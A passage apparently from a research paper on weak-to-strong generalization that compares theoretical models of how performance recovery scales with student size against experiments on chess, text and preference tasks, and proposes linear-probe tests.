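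The models also differ from the experiments in how they treat the ceiling. In the disagreement bound with an expressible target, the ceiling's error is zero at every size, so recovery and student error always move in opposite directions. The other analyses mostly compare the student with its supervisor and leave the ceiling out. For OpenAI's chess students, however, the rising ceiling accounts for much of the fall in recovery. To explain how recovery changes with size, a theory has to predict what larger models gain from true labels as well as from weak ones.

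Besides being wider, a larger language model usually has more layers and has learned more from pretraining. Finetuning also changes its internal features along with the final layer. The mathematical models with random features or a fixed representation leave out most of this.

The models' assumptions come closest to holding for linear probes on frozen students, which also showed the upward trend on text. The most direct way to test the models on the other two tasks, chess and preferences, would be to train probes on students of several sizes under one supervisor.
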